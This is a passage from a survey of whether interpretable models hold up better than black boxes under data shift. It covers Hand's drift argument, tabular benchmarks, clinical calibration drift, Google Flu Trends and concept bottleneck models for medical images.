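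*Priors*, or starting beliefs about a model's weights, are a gentler method. Suppose a small, unrepresentative sample suggests that smoking changes a risk score by −0.2, but experts expect +0.5. If both estimates are equally uncertain, a standard Bayesian calculation averages them to +0.15. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes LoID, a method that gets priors from a language model and is meant for unrepresentative training data. A person can inspect or change the prior for each weight. Tabular foundation models also have priors, learned from synthetic tables, but nobody can edit those one input at a time. Having editable priors seems to be an advantage of interpretable models, provided that somebody checks them.

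### Hand's argument about drift

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) gave a broader reason to prefer simple classifiers. He argued that simple models capture the largest patterns in the data, while complex models gain their extra accuracy from small details, which are most likely to change if the population drifts.

Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a 1930s method that uses a weighted sum, with the best published result on each of ten randomly chosen data sets. The linear method achieved between 85 and 100 per cent of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. On one image data set, for example, that guess was wrong 76 per cent of the time, the linear method 8.3 per cent and the best method 1.4 per cent.

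He then trained a linear model and a decision tree on 2,500 early customers in a British bank's data on personal loans from 1993 to 1997, and tested both on later customers. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to shrink around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank could not have known how its early customers' loans turned out until about then. By the time it could have used the tree, much of the advantage would have gone.

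The comparison is weak evidence for interpretable models in general, because Hand's "complicated" classifier was a decision tree, which is itself usually considered interpretable. It supports simple models over slightly less simple ones. The tree's lead also shrank, but the tree did not clearly fall behind the simpler model.

Drift is more likely to erase a complex model's lead in accuracy than to put a simple model ahead. Suppose a complex and a simple credit model disagree about 10 per cent of applicants, and the complex one is right in 60 per cent of those cases. Its accuracy is then 2 percentage points higher. If drift makes its extra details useless, each model is right in half of those cases and the lead disappears. The simple model moves ahead only if the details become misleading.

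Jerome Friedman, who developed gradient boosting, replied to Hand in the same journal. His *Comment* (2006) pointed out that the linear method made nearly six times as many errors as the best method on the image data. If a machine that reads postcodes makes twice as many mistakes, the post office pays twice as much to redirect letters, whatever share of the possible improvement the machine achieves.

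Friedman also denied that old methods resist drift better. The remedy for drift is to fit the training data less closely, and modern methods have a setting for this called *regularisation*. It lets a developer vary a boosted model from a constant prediction to a highly detailed one. Friedman advised developers who expect drift to regularise more heavily than standard tests on held-out data indicate, because those data come from before the drift.

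Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepted this but asked how anyone would know the right amount. If developers cannot estimate the coming change, he saw no reason to expect a heavily regularised modern method to do better than a simple old one. He concluded that "simple is better" when the peculiarities of a problem are unknown. He suggested that the two men had different problems in mind, since borrowers' behaviour changes faster than the systems that engineers study. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected more examples of complex models failing. Hand replied that a critic could always answer any single example by building a still more elaborate model that handled it.

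Hand's argument is a good reason not to give up much for a small advantage in accuracy, especially in lending, but it is a weaker reason to expect the interpretable model to be more accurate after the data change.

### Two signals, one of them spurious

A simple model can also fail completely if its main pattern is the one that changes. Suppose two outcomes are equally common and a model has two yes-or-no signals. The stable signal agrees with the outcome 80 per cent of the time, before and after the shift. The spurious signal agrees 90 per cent of the time in training and 40 per cent afterwards. For a given outcome, the two signals are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives this table:

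| Which signals are right | In training | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 32% |
| Only the spurious signal | 18% | 8% |
| Only the stable signal | 8% | 48% |
| Neither | 2% | 12% |

The best rule that uses only one signal follows the spurious one, which is right 90 per cent of the time in training, against 80 per cent for the stable one. The best model that uses both signals makes exactly the same predictions. It follows both signals when they agree, and follows the spurious one when they disagree, because in training the spurious signal alone is right more than twice as often as the stable signal alone (18 per cent of all cases against 8). A logistic regression would give the spurious signal a weight of 2.20 and the stable one 1.39, so its prediction would also match the spurious signal whenever the two disagree.

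Both models therefore fall from 90 to 40 per cent accuracy, so using fewer inputs gives no protection here. A developer who knew which signal was stable could have built a model on that one alone, and it would have been 80 per cent accurate throughout. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar simulation with shape and colour. Colour agreed with the label 98 per cent of the time in training and 2 per cent afterwards. A model trained in the ordinary way was 14 per cent accurate after the shift, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85 per cent.

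The second signal is still useful as a warning. The two signals differ in 26 per cent of training cases and 56 per cent of cases after the shift, and staff could notice that increase before learning any outcomes. Someone who saw only the spurious signal would notice no change, because it is still "yes" half the time.

Extra inputs can also keep predictions more accurate when data change. Suppose there are three independent stable signals, each right 80 per cent of the time. The best one-signal rule still follows the spurious signal, so its accuracy falls from 90 to 40 per cent after the shift. The best model with all four signals overrules the spurious one when all three stable signals disagree with it. Its accuracy falls from 94 to 70 per cent, which is higher than the one-signal rule's both before and after the shift.

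### Accuracy before and after a shift

In many experiments, the models that are most accurate on familiar data are also the most accurate on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, mostly on photographs. They plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy, after stretching both scales so that differences near 0 and 100 per cent count for more. The points often lay close to a straight line:

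Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and a and b depend on the shift. For 1,060 models that recognise everyday objects, tested on a newly collected set of pictures, the line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation. Classical methods, including logistic regression, lay on the same line as deep networks. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data moved it along the line but not off it.

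On an invented line with a = −0.5 and b = 1, a model that is 80 per cent accurate before the shift is 63 per cent accurate afterwards, and one that starts at 90 per cent falls to 78. The more accurate model loses 12 points rather than 17 and is still the more accurate of the two. If a shift behaves like this, choosing a less accurate model because it is interpretable means accepting lower accuracy before the shift and a larger drop after it.

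If the same pattern holds on tabular data, a good GA2M should nearly tie with boosted trees after a shift, because it nearly ties with them on familiar data. Gardner and colleagues found a linear trend across their 15 tabular tasks. But their 19 kinds of model included no linear model, rule list or GAM, so they did not test whether interpretable models follow it.

The line also gives a fairer test of robustness than the shift gap. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines *effective robustness* as how far a model's accuracy after a shift exceeds what the usual trend predicts from its accuracy before the shift. In the invented example, an interpretable model that fell from 80 to 70 per cent would have about 7 points of effective robustness, but it would still make more mistakes than the black box that fell from 90 to 78.

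Miller and colleagues reported exceptions. Models that were all about 95 per cent accurate on breast tissue slides from the hospitals in their training data ranged from 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 95 per cent on slides from a new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied these slides further in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of several networks many times and pushed some copies to rely on different features. Across the copies, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the old ones and then fell. They found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other data sets.

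Earlier studies could miss this trade-off if they kept only the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy, because they would discard models that were less accurate in-distribution but more accurate on other data. Teney and colleagues also proved, for linear regression, that adding a spurious feature can reduce error before a shift and increase it afterwards. A sparse linear model can therefore be more robust if it leaves out the spurious feature.

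They expect the line to hold for mild shifts and to break down as more features become misleading. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the line to test sets that contain no harmful change in spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that a line that holds for a whole test set can fail for groups of cases within it. A hospital can reasonably choose the most accurate model if it expects only a slightly different mix of patients, but it cannot rely on the line if its records contain a strong local quirk.

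### Adversarial training and clearer gradient maps

In one well-known case, making a network more robust often makes it easier to interpret. An *adversarial perturbation* is a tiny change to an image, often invisible to people, calculated to make a network fail. In adversarial training, developers make such changes to the training images and teach the network to answer correctly anyway. Networks trained this way often have more meaningful *gradient maps*, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score. For example, the map may trace the outline of a dog where an ordinary network's map looks like static.

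A linear score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, shows roughly why. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the score can fall by as much as

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Training against the attack therefore penalises every weight, and only pixels that help prediction enough to offset the penalty keep large weights. In a deep network, the gradient plays a similar role to the weights.

Here the developers trained the network for robustness and got a clearer map as a by-product. This doesn't show that choosing an interpretable model makes predictions more robust, because the network is still a black box, and resisting tiny changes to pixels is different from handling data from a new hospital.

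Some researchers try to use explanations to make models more robust. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) trains one classifier to recognise the label and another to recognise a confounder, such as the background. It penalises overlap between their gradient maps, which discourages the label classifier from relying on the confounder. The paper calls interpretability a "catalyst" for robustness, but the trained classifier is still a black box, and someone has to identify the confounder before training.

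## Tests under data shift: tables, medical records and forecasts

Each of these mechanisms can help in one setting and do harm in another, so only experiments can show how much they matter. The most useful experiments test an interpretable model and a black box under the same shift, but there are surprisingly few of them. The shift can be *natural*, meaning that the test cases come from a later year, another region or a different group of people, or *constructed*, meaning that researchers choose which cases to keep out of the training data. Researchers can make a constructed shift as severe as they like, but it may not resemble any change that a hospital or a bank faces.

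### Cutting holes in the data

The most direct test compares CoGA2M, the spline-based GA2M, with LightGBM, a version of boosted trees. Dimitriadis and colleagues used tables of numbers with a numerical outcome, such as the strength of a concrete mix. In each table, they held out the cases in a middle region of the data as the test set and trained both models on the cases around it. This is a constructed diversity shift, because the training data contain no cases like those in the test set.

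The researchers wanted regions that were hard to predict from their surroundings, so they set two programs against each other:

1. An evolutionary search proposes a batch of 20 regions.
2. For each region, a simple learner trains on the cases outside and predicts the cases inside.
3. The search proposes a new batch that resembles the regions where the learner did worst.
4. Each time the learner's score falls to a new low, the software saves that division of the data.

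Dimitriadis and colleagues ran the search five times on each table. They then tested CoGA2M and LightGBM on the hardest divisions, which they obtained for 40 tables. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does only as well as predicting the average outcome for every test case, and negative for a model that does worse.

They left out 18 tables, for reasons given below, and compared the models on the other 22. CoGA2M's R² fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of those 22, and its average fall was 0.247 smaller. To check whether this difference could be due to chance, they used a bootstrap, which redraws the 22 results at random thousands of times with repeats allowed. It gave p = 0.006 and a 95 per cent interval for the average difference of 0.05 to 0.49.

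That result concerns the shift gap, but CoGA2M usually did better on final accuracy too. Its R² after the shift was higher on 16 of the 22 tables. These four examples show how much the results varied:

| Data set | CoGA2M, before → after | LightGBM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 0.995 → 0.904 | 0.992 → −0.275 |
| Concrete strength | 0.934 → 0.750 | 0.909 → 0.478 |
| Houses | 0.810 → 0.568 | 0.839 → 0.573 |
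| Bias correction | 0.924 → 0.111 | 0.933 → 0.748 |

On the houses data, CoGA2M lost less accuracy under the shift but was still slightly less accurate afterward. Such cases were rare. CoGA2M was also more accurate on 15 of the 22 tables before the shift, so choosing it would usually not have reduced accuracy on familiar data.

Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest that CoGA2M has an advantage because it uses features only one or two at a time. Suppose a table has six features that vary evenly and independently, and someone removes every case that lies in the middle half of all six. A model that uses all six together then has no data in that region. But CoGA2M fits curves to single features and heat maps to pairs. About 97 per cent of the cases in the middle half of any one feature remain, as do about 94 per cent of those in the middle half of any two. If the outcome is a sum of such curves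 and heat maps, CoGA2M has nearly all the data it needs to predict the missing cases.

### The 18 tables left out

Dimitriadis and colleagues chose the 22 tables after seeing both models' scores. They left out tables where both models scored below zero after the shift, where both stayed above 0.9, or where neither reached 0.5 on familiar data. Together these rules favoured CoGA2M, although each is reasonable on its own. LightGBM was more accurate after the shift on 12 of the 18 excluded tables. Over all 40 tables, the two models nearly tied, with CoGA2M more accurate on 22 and LightGBM on 18.

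The excluded tables also include CoGA2M's worst failures. On two closely related tables, cpu-act and cpu-small, its R² fell to −111 and −232, while LightGBM's fell to −5.7 and −5.5. An R² of −232 means that the squared errors were 233 times as large as those from always predicting the average. LightGBM is less likely to make errors that large, because its predictions stay roughly within the range of the training outcomes. Products of splines can take extreme values where there are no data, and Dimitriadis and colleagues noticed sharp bends in some of CoGA2M's heat maps in places with no cases.

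The laptop-price table should have been excluded but was kept. Both models scored below zero on it, and it gave CoGA2M its biggest advantage. Without it, the average advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.16. A t-test on the remaining 21 tables gives p ≈ 0.03, so the smaller shift gap does not depend on that table.

How the researchers cut the holes may also matter. Their search usually used *nearest neighbours*, a learner that predicts a case from the outcomes of the most similar training cases. Boosted trees also average over groups of similar cases, so they may tend to predict poorly in the same regions. CoGA2M was more accurate after the shift on 13 of the 16 compared tables cut this way, and on three of the six cut with another learner, support vector regression. Six tables are too few to prove a bias, and Dimitriadis and colleagues preferred nearest neighbours because they expected it to bias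 the comparison least.

The only comparison was with LightGBM, not with an EBM or a plain GAM, so it is unclear whether CoGA2M benefited from adding up separate effects, from smooth curves or from something else in its training. This matters to anyone who would rather use an EBM, which adds up separate effects but has step-shaped curves.

CoGA2M also represents interpretable models poorly, because it has too many heat maps for most people to study. The test is fairly good evidence that models built from one- and two-feature effects can cope with gaps in the data, though they occasionally fail badly. It is much weaker evidence about rule lists or scorecards.

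### Changing the outcomes

Billa and colleagues shifted the outcomes instead of the features, and tested only interpretable models. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed how common the outcome was. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients return to hospital. An ordinary test set of 250 would include about 50 of them, but a shifted one could include up to 100. In that case, 40 per cent of the test patients would return, compared with only 13 per cent of the remaining 750.

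For numerical outcomes, the researchers sorted the cases by outcome, divided them into quarters, and tested the models on each quarter after training them on the other three. For example, a model might be trained on the cheapest 75 per cent of houses and then used to predict the prices of the most expensive 25 per cent.

The ranking of the methods hardly changed on numerical outcomes. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN (the GAM that uses small neural networks) still led. Decision trees and the linear model with added squares and products did relatively worse than before, while LASSO, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, did relatively better. A tree trained only on cheap houses can't predict a high price, which is the same problem as with the long hospital stays earlier. A squared term can make predictions too extreme, because it grows quickly outside the range of the training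 data.

On yes-or-no outcomes, the results overlapped too much to rank the methods clearly before or after the shift. A numerical table's properties, such as its size and linearity, also predicted the best method less well after the shift.

These rankings count against the idea that the simplest model is the safest. If simplicity alone protected a model from this kind of shift, ordinary linear regression should have overtaken the EBM, and it did not. The rankings compare only final accuracy, so they don't show how far each method's accuracy fell. They also can't show whether a black box would have done better or worse.

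### Fifteen natural shifts

Gardner and colleagues built their TableShift benchmark from natural shifts, such as a change of school or region. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a well-tuned boosted-tree model lost on seven of the 15 tasks.

| What the model predicts | What differs in the new cases | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
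| Whether a homeowner repays a credit line | Risk score from an outside agency | 22.6 |
| Who has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Who voted in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Income above $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

Across all the tasks and 19 methods, accuracy before the shift correlated with accuracy afterwards at 0.81. No method consistently beat boosted trees. Accuracy fell more where the outcome had become much more or less common. That change in frequency and accuracy before the shift together accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in final accuracy. Most of this variation is between tasks, however, so models on the same task could still differ by a percentage point or two, which might matter to a bank.

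The 19 methods were boosted trees, neural networks and training techniques meant to make models more robust. They included no linear model, single tree or GAM. TableShift therefore covers natural shifts, which the tests of CoGA2M lack, but it doesn't cover interpretable models.

The credit task would be a good place to add an interpretable model. It uses the FICO data, on which Rudin's two-layer model and six others had performed about equally well. Gardner and colleagues divided the applicants by an outside agency's risk score, apparently the same score that boosted trees had relied on much more heavily than the two-layer model had. The two-layer model might therefore perform better under this shift. It might also do just as badly, because people with low and high scores differ in many other ways, including how often they default. The data are public, so this test would be easy to run.

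Gardner and colleagues kept a task in their benchmark only if well-tuned standard models lost accuracy on it. Other kinds of model therefore start with a slight advantage, which anyone running the benchmark should allow for.

### Kidney injuries over nine years

Hospitals have produced more comparisons that include simple models, because doctors have used regression for decades and medical records span many years. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models to predict which patients would suffer sudden kidney damage during a hospital stay. Some were regressions, and the others included a random forest and a neural network. The researchers trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them on each of the next nine years, so the shift in the data was natural.

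*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the models ranked patients about as well as before, with an AUC of around 0.75. But their calibration deteriorated, and all of them increasingly overestimated risk. One reason is that the injuries became rarer, falling from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent of patients, so a model that kept predicting the old rate would predict too many.

The overestimates grew over time for the regressions but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. The black boxes were therefore more robust to changes in calibration, though this comparison does not measure accuracy.

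A regression can be right on average but wrong about particular groups. Suppose it misses an interaction and gives two equally large groups a 10 per cent risk, when the true risks are 8 and 12 per cent. If the lower-risk group later makes up three quarters of the patients, the true average falls to 9 per cent, but the regression's average prediction stays at 10. A forest that had learned both risks would predict an average of 9. A GA2M could learn them too, as long as the interaction involved only two features.

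*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same hospitals, fits this explanation. It also covers models that predict death within 30 days of admission, where the forest and the neural network were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients than most of the regressions. The exception was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights towards zero during training. It drifted about as little as the forest, and it is as easy to read as any other logistic regression. This supports Friedman's reply to Hand that regularisation protects against drift, and it suggests that how developers train a regression can matter as much as whether they replace it with a black box.

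A readable formula's predictions can become much less accurate over time. EuroSCORE is a published formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate EuroSCORE predicted rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent, while the actual rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent.

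### Studies that disagree

Other medical studies do not consistently favour either kind of model. Many report the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when a model's predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so high risks tend to be too high and low risks too low, while a slope above 1 means they are too close together. The table shows slopes from two natural shifts.

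| Prediction | New cases | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Later patients | about 1 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.88–0.93 | not given |
| Type 1 or type 2 diabetes | A separate group of patients | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* reports the readmission figures from a study by Iwagami and co-authors. Logistic regression kept its calibration best in that study, the reverse of the kidney injury result. In the diabetes study, *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, boosted trees and the neural network had calibration values closer to 1 than logistic regression did, while the random forest's was much further from 1.

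The review concludes that logistic regression often stays well calibrated when data drift, but its examples are mixed. In one study of deaths among dialysis patients, logistic regression's calibration slope was as high as 1.57, where 1 is ideal. Because results vary this much, a hospital can't tell from a model's type how well it will stay calibrated.

A model's AUC can stay high on new patients even when its predicted risks are inaccurate. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a random forest for thyroid cancer that still had an AUC of nearly 0.90 on patients from elsewhere. However, its calibration slope was 0.30, and only about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. The paper calls the model explainable, but a random forest is a black box in the sense used here.

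*Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems after hospitals began using them and found that calibration usually deteriorated before the AUC did. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which features were available than with changes in the patients. If that is typical, a hospital's record-keeping may matter more than the choice between a regression model and a random forest.

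### When heart rate got a new code

In 2008, a Boston hospital replaced the software for its intensive care records, creating an extreme case of data shift. Every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that relied on item 211 no longer received heart rates, although nurses were still measuring them.

The public version of these records disguises the dates, so most studies mix the years together. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, got permission to use the real years. They used the first 24 hours of each of 21,877 stays to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. They compared logistic regression with a random forest and two neural networks, LSTM and GRU-D, which process the measurements hour by hour. For each year from 2003, they trained the models on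 all earlier years and tested them on that year.

They also tried a version in which people with medical expertise had grouped the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts. The two codes for heart rate then became one feature, as did three ways of measuring blood sugar.

| Model | Average AUC, raw codes | Largest fall, raw codes | Average AUC, grouped | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
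| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

The interpretable model, logistic regression, had the smallest fall in performance under data shift with either kind of input. The random forest, a black box, still had the highest average AUC over the years with both. With grouped inputs, its AUC averaged 0.04 higher than logistic regression's and varied slightly less from year to year.

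The grouping made a bigger difference than the choice of model. It cut the forest's largest fall from 0.29 to 0.06 and raised every model's average AUC. Meaningful inputs protected both black boxes and logistic regression. Results were similar for predicting stays longer than three days, where grouping cut the forest's largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03.

Two automatic methods were less reliable than the manual grouping. One used a statistical formula to compress the raw measurements into fewer numbers, and the other matched the measurements' descriptions to a medical dictionary. But the manual grouping is specific to this hospital's software, so another hospital would have to make its own.

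Retraining each year did not solve the problem, because the earlier records contained no examples of the new codes when they arrived. Most of the models using raw codes were slow to recover. Only GRU-D began to recover after about two years. Mixing the years together would have hidden much of this. On raw codes, the forest's AUC was 0.82 when the researchers ignored dates but averaged 0.76 when they tested it year by year.

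Nestor and colleagues also describe a study by Jung and Shah (2015) that fits Hand's argument about drift more closely. The researchers used models to predict how wounds would heal. The most complex models had a clear advantage when the training and test data both mixed patients from different years. When the models were tested on later patients instead, drift removed most of that lead, though the simple models did not move ahead.

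### One data point against Google Flu Trends

A very simple rule beat Google Flu Trends, a well-known model whose workings were secret, at forecasting influenza. Google launched the model in 2008 to estimate flu-like illness in the United States from people's searches. Official figures take one to three weeks to appear, according to *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015), so a good estimate from searches would have given doctors an earlier warning. Google never published its raw data, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results.

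Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's search-based flu estimates with the *recency heuristic*, which predicts that flu will account for the same proportion of doctor visits this week as in the most recent week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic's forecasts were more accurate, a result that concerns final accuracy. The data shift was natural, because people's reasons for searching changed.

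Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* gives one reason for Google's errors. During the swine flu outbreak, many people searched for flu-related terms out of curiosity, and the algorithm could not distinguish them from people who felt ill.

An invented example shows why the rule is hard to beat. Suppose flu accounts for 2.0 per cent of visits in one week and 2.5, 3.0 and 2.8 per cent in the next three. If each figure is available a week later, the rule predicts 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, with errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 points. A search-based model that overestimates by half, because some searches come from curiosity rather than illness, predicts 3.75, 4.5 and 4.2, with errors of 1.25, 1.5 and 1.4 points. The rule is always a week behind, but each new figure corrects it. A longer reporting delay would make it less accurate, especially while an epidemic was growing quickly.

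Simplicity may not be the only reason for the rule's success. The rule uses new data every week, while Google fitted its model to figures from 2003 to 2008 and rarely changed it. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) mentions only one update, a poorly documented one in 2009, although Behavioral Scientist counts three. The paper concludes that declining accuracy over time was a major reason Google Flu Trends missed the 2011–12 flu season.

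Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability. Castle agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but doubts that simplicity itself makes forecasts more accurate. The alternatives fit into a small table:

| | Rarely updated | Uses recent official figures |
|---|---|---|
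| Past flu figures only | The 2003–2008 average for each week | Recency heuristic |
| Search data | Google Flu Trends | ARGO |

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared opposite corners of this table, so their result can't separate the effects of simplicity and recent data. The other two corners support Castle. A forecast that used the 2003–2008 average for each week would be about as simple as the recency heuristic, but it could not have responded to swine flu. ARGO, which combines search data with recent flu figures, was more accurate than every version of Google Flu Trends, even though its developers had only lower-quality public search data.

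Katsikopoulos and colleagues can fairly answer that simple rules adapt quickly partly because they are simple. The recency heuristic has no weights, so nobody has to decide when to refit them. Someone has to decide each season whether to leave a larger model alone, recalibrate its output or retrain it. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* tries to formalise that decision. A small health department might keep a simple model up to date for years but let a complicated one become outdated.

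## Tests under data shift: images and language models

When a Boston hospital changed its software, grouping the raw codes into clinical concepts protected predictions better than switching to a simpler model. Concept bottleneck models apply a similar idea to images by representing each picture in named concepts before producing an answer. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, reported the strongest result for this approach with KnoBo, a concept bottleneck model for chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions.

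Yang and colleagues suspected that the design of image networks suits everyday photographs but not medical scans. To check, they gave a large network random weights and trained only a linear classifier on its output. On everyday photographs, this classifier was 30.7 per cent accurate, compared with 16.0 per cent for a linear classifier that used the raw pixels. On X-rays, it was 50.6 per cent accurate, slightly worse than the 53.2 per cent from raw pixels. A network trained on a few thousand scans therefore has little to keep it from learning accidental patterns, and they wanted to use medical literature to guide it.

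### Concepts from medical articles

KnoBo gets its concepts in a loop:

1. Software searches 5.5 million medical articles for the name of each disease.
2. GPT-4 reads the ten best matches and writes yes-or-no questions that a person could answer from the image alone, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (hazy patches in the lung). The questions may not contain the name of the disease.
3. Each question becomes a new search, and the loop continues until there are about 200 questions. The developers keep the 150 that software can answer most accurately.

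The model learns to answer each question from 2,000 reports that doctors wrote about other X-rays, which a language model labels yes or no. A logistic regression is trained to predict these labels from the output of a frozen image network, and a final linear layer turns the 150 answers into a diagnosis. Two medical students rated a sample of the X-ray questions at 3.70 out of 4 for relevance, but only 2.77 for whether someone could verify the answer from the image.

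The medical literature also influences the final layer. For each concept and diagnosis, a language model gives an expected sign, s, which is +1 if the concept should count towards the diagnosis and −1 if it should count against it. Training minimises

(error on diagnoses) + average of |tanh(w) − s|

where w is the concept's weight, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. If s is +1, a weight of 1 adds 0.24 to the average's numerator and a weight of −1 adds 1.76. The layer can still contradict the literature, but only if the training data favour doing so strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. Since s is never zero, the penalty also pushes irrelevant concepts to count for something.

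### Ten reversed shortcuts

Each of the ten tests has two diagnoses and a *confounder*, a characteristic that should not decide between them. In the training images, each diagnosis comes entirely from a different group of patients. For example, all the patients with a collapsed lung might be men and all those with fluid around the lung women. The test images reverse the pattern. This constructed correlation shift is extreme, because a model that has learned only the confounder gets every test case wrong. The table gives accuracy before and after the reversal for KnoBo and for a large network fine-tuned on the same images.

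| Confounder | Fine-tuned network | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: sex | 97.0 → 30.9 | 88.6 → 78.6 |
| X-rays: age | 97.4 → 3.2 | 88.8 → 38.8 |
| X-rays: standing or lying down | 99.7 → 2.7 | 95.7 → 45.3 |
| X-rays: race | 89.4 → 48.2 | 84.0 → 79.0 |
| X-rays: source of the images | 99.9 → 0.1 | 91.6 → 52.3 |
| Skin: sex | 92.0 → 69.0 | 84.0 → 79.7 |
| Skin: age | 95.0 → 61.3 | 88.0 → 67.7 |
| Skin: part of the body | 94.8 → 38.3 | 80.7 → 58.8 |
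| Skin: skin colour | 96.9 → 59.2 | 89.2 → 75.8 |
| Skin: hospital | 99.2 → 10.0 | 88.2 → 77.5 |

After the reversal, KnoBo was on average 41.8 percentage points more accurate than the fine-tuned network on X-rays and 22.9 points more accurate on skin lesions. Yang and colleagues give 70.5 as the average of KnoBo's five skin scores, but those scores average 71.9, so the second gain should be about 24 points. KnoBo's accuracy also fell less under the shift, and it was ahead on all ten tests.

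Much of the X-ray gain comes from how badly the other network did. Both diagnoses are equally common in every test, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. KnoBo scored below 50 per cent when the confounder was age or position, and barely above it when the confounder was the source of the images. It had still learned to use the confounder in those tests, though less than the other network had. Some medically sensible findings are more common in old people, so a list of sensible concepts can't remove all information about a patient's age.

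On familiar data, KnoBo was 7 points less accurate than the fine-tuned network on X-rays and almost 10 points less accurate on skin lesions. Much of that loss comes from relying less on the confounder, as KnoBo was designed to do. Its accuracy on ten other data sets without an added confounder is a better guide to how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy. On those X-ray sets, KnoBo averaged 73.1 per cent, against 70.2 for the fine-tuned network and 73.8 for a linear classifier on a frozen network. On the skin lesion sets, it averaged 78.1 per cent, against 84.3 for the fine-tuned network. The skin data had no doctors' reports to learn from, so GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, wrote descriptions instead. Yang and colleagues think this made the concept predictors worse.

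KnoBo at least kept most of its accuracy on familiar X-rays. Yang and colleagues mention another bottleneck that Yan and co-authors built in 2023. It did well on X-rays from elsewhere but lost a lot of accuracy on familiar ones.

### Birds on new backgrounds

The first paper on concept bottleneck models included a test of this kind. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species. The ordinary network was then about 37 per cent accurate, while the three bottleneck models were between 50 and 52 per cent accurate.

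Koh and colleagues suggested that the bottlenecks did better because species share concepts. If 20 species have blue wings, blue wings appear in training against 20 kinds of background, so the background is little help in predicting wing colour. But each species appears against only one kind, so a network that learns species directly can use the background as a clue.

As with the knee X-rays, some of the bottlenecks' advantage may come from the concept labels, which the ordinary network in this test did not have.

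### Which concepts clinicians look at

Two later papers tested bottlenecks on natural shifts. *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) trained models to classify white blood cells into five types using images from one source, then tested them on images from two other sources, made with different microscopes and stains. It scored the models by F1, averaged over the five types. For each type, F1 combines the share of that type's cells that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that type that are right.

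A pathologist looked at 50 cells and rated how important each of 11 concepts was for recognising each cell type. For eosinophils, for instance, granule colour matters a lot and cell shape very little. During training, the software deletes one concept at a time and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. It penalises the model if the change is small for an important concept or large for an unimportant one.

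The bottlenecks had F1 scores above 99 on familiar cells but did much worse on new ones. Using the pathologist's ratings recovered some of the loss. Pang and colleagues also trained a version with random priorities to check whether the ratings were responsible for the improvement.

| | First new source | Second new source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 66.3 | 54.5 |
| Random priorities | 67.4 | 52.7 |
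| Pathologist's priorities | 70.5 | 58.4 |

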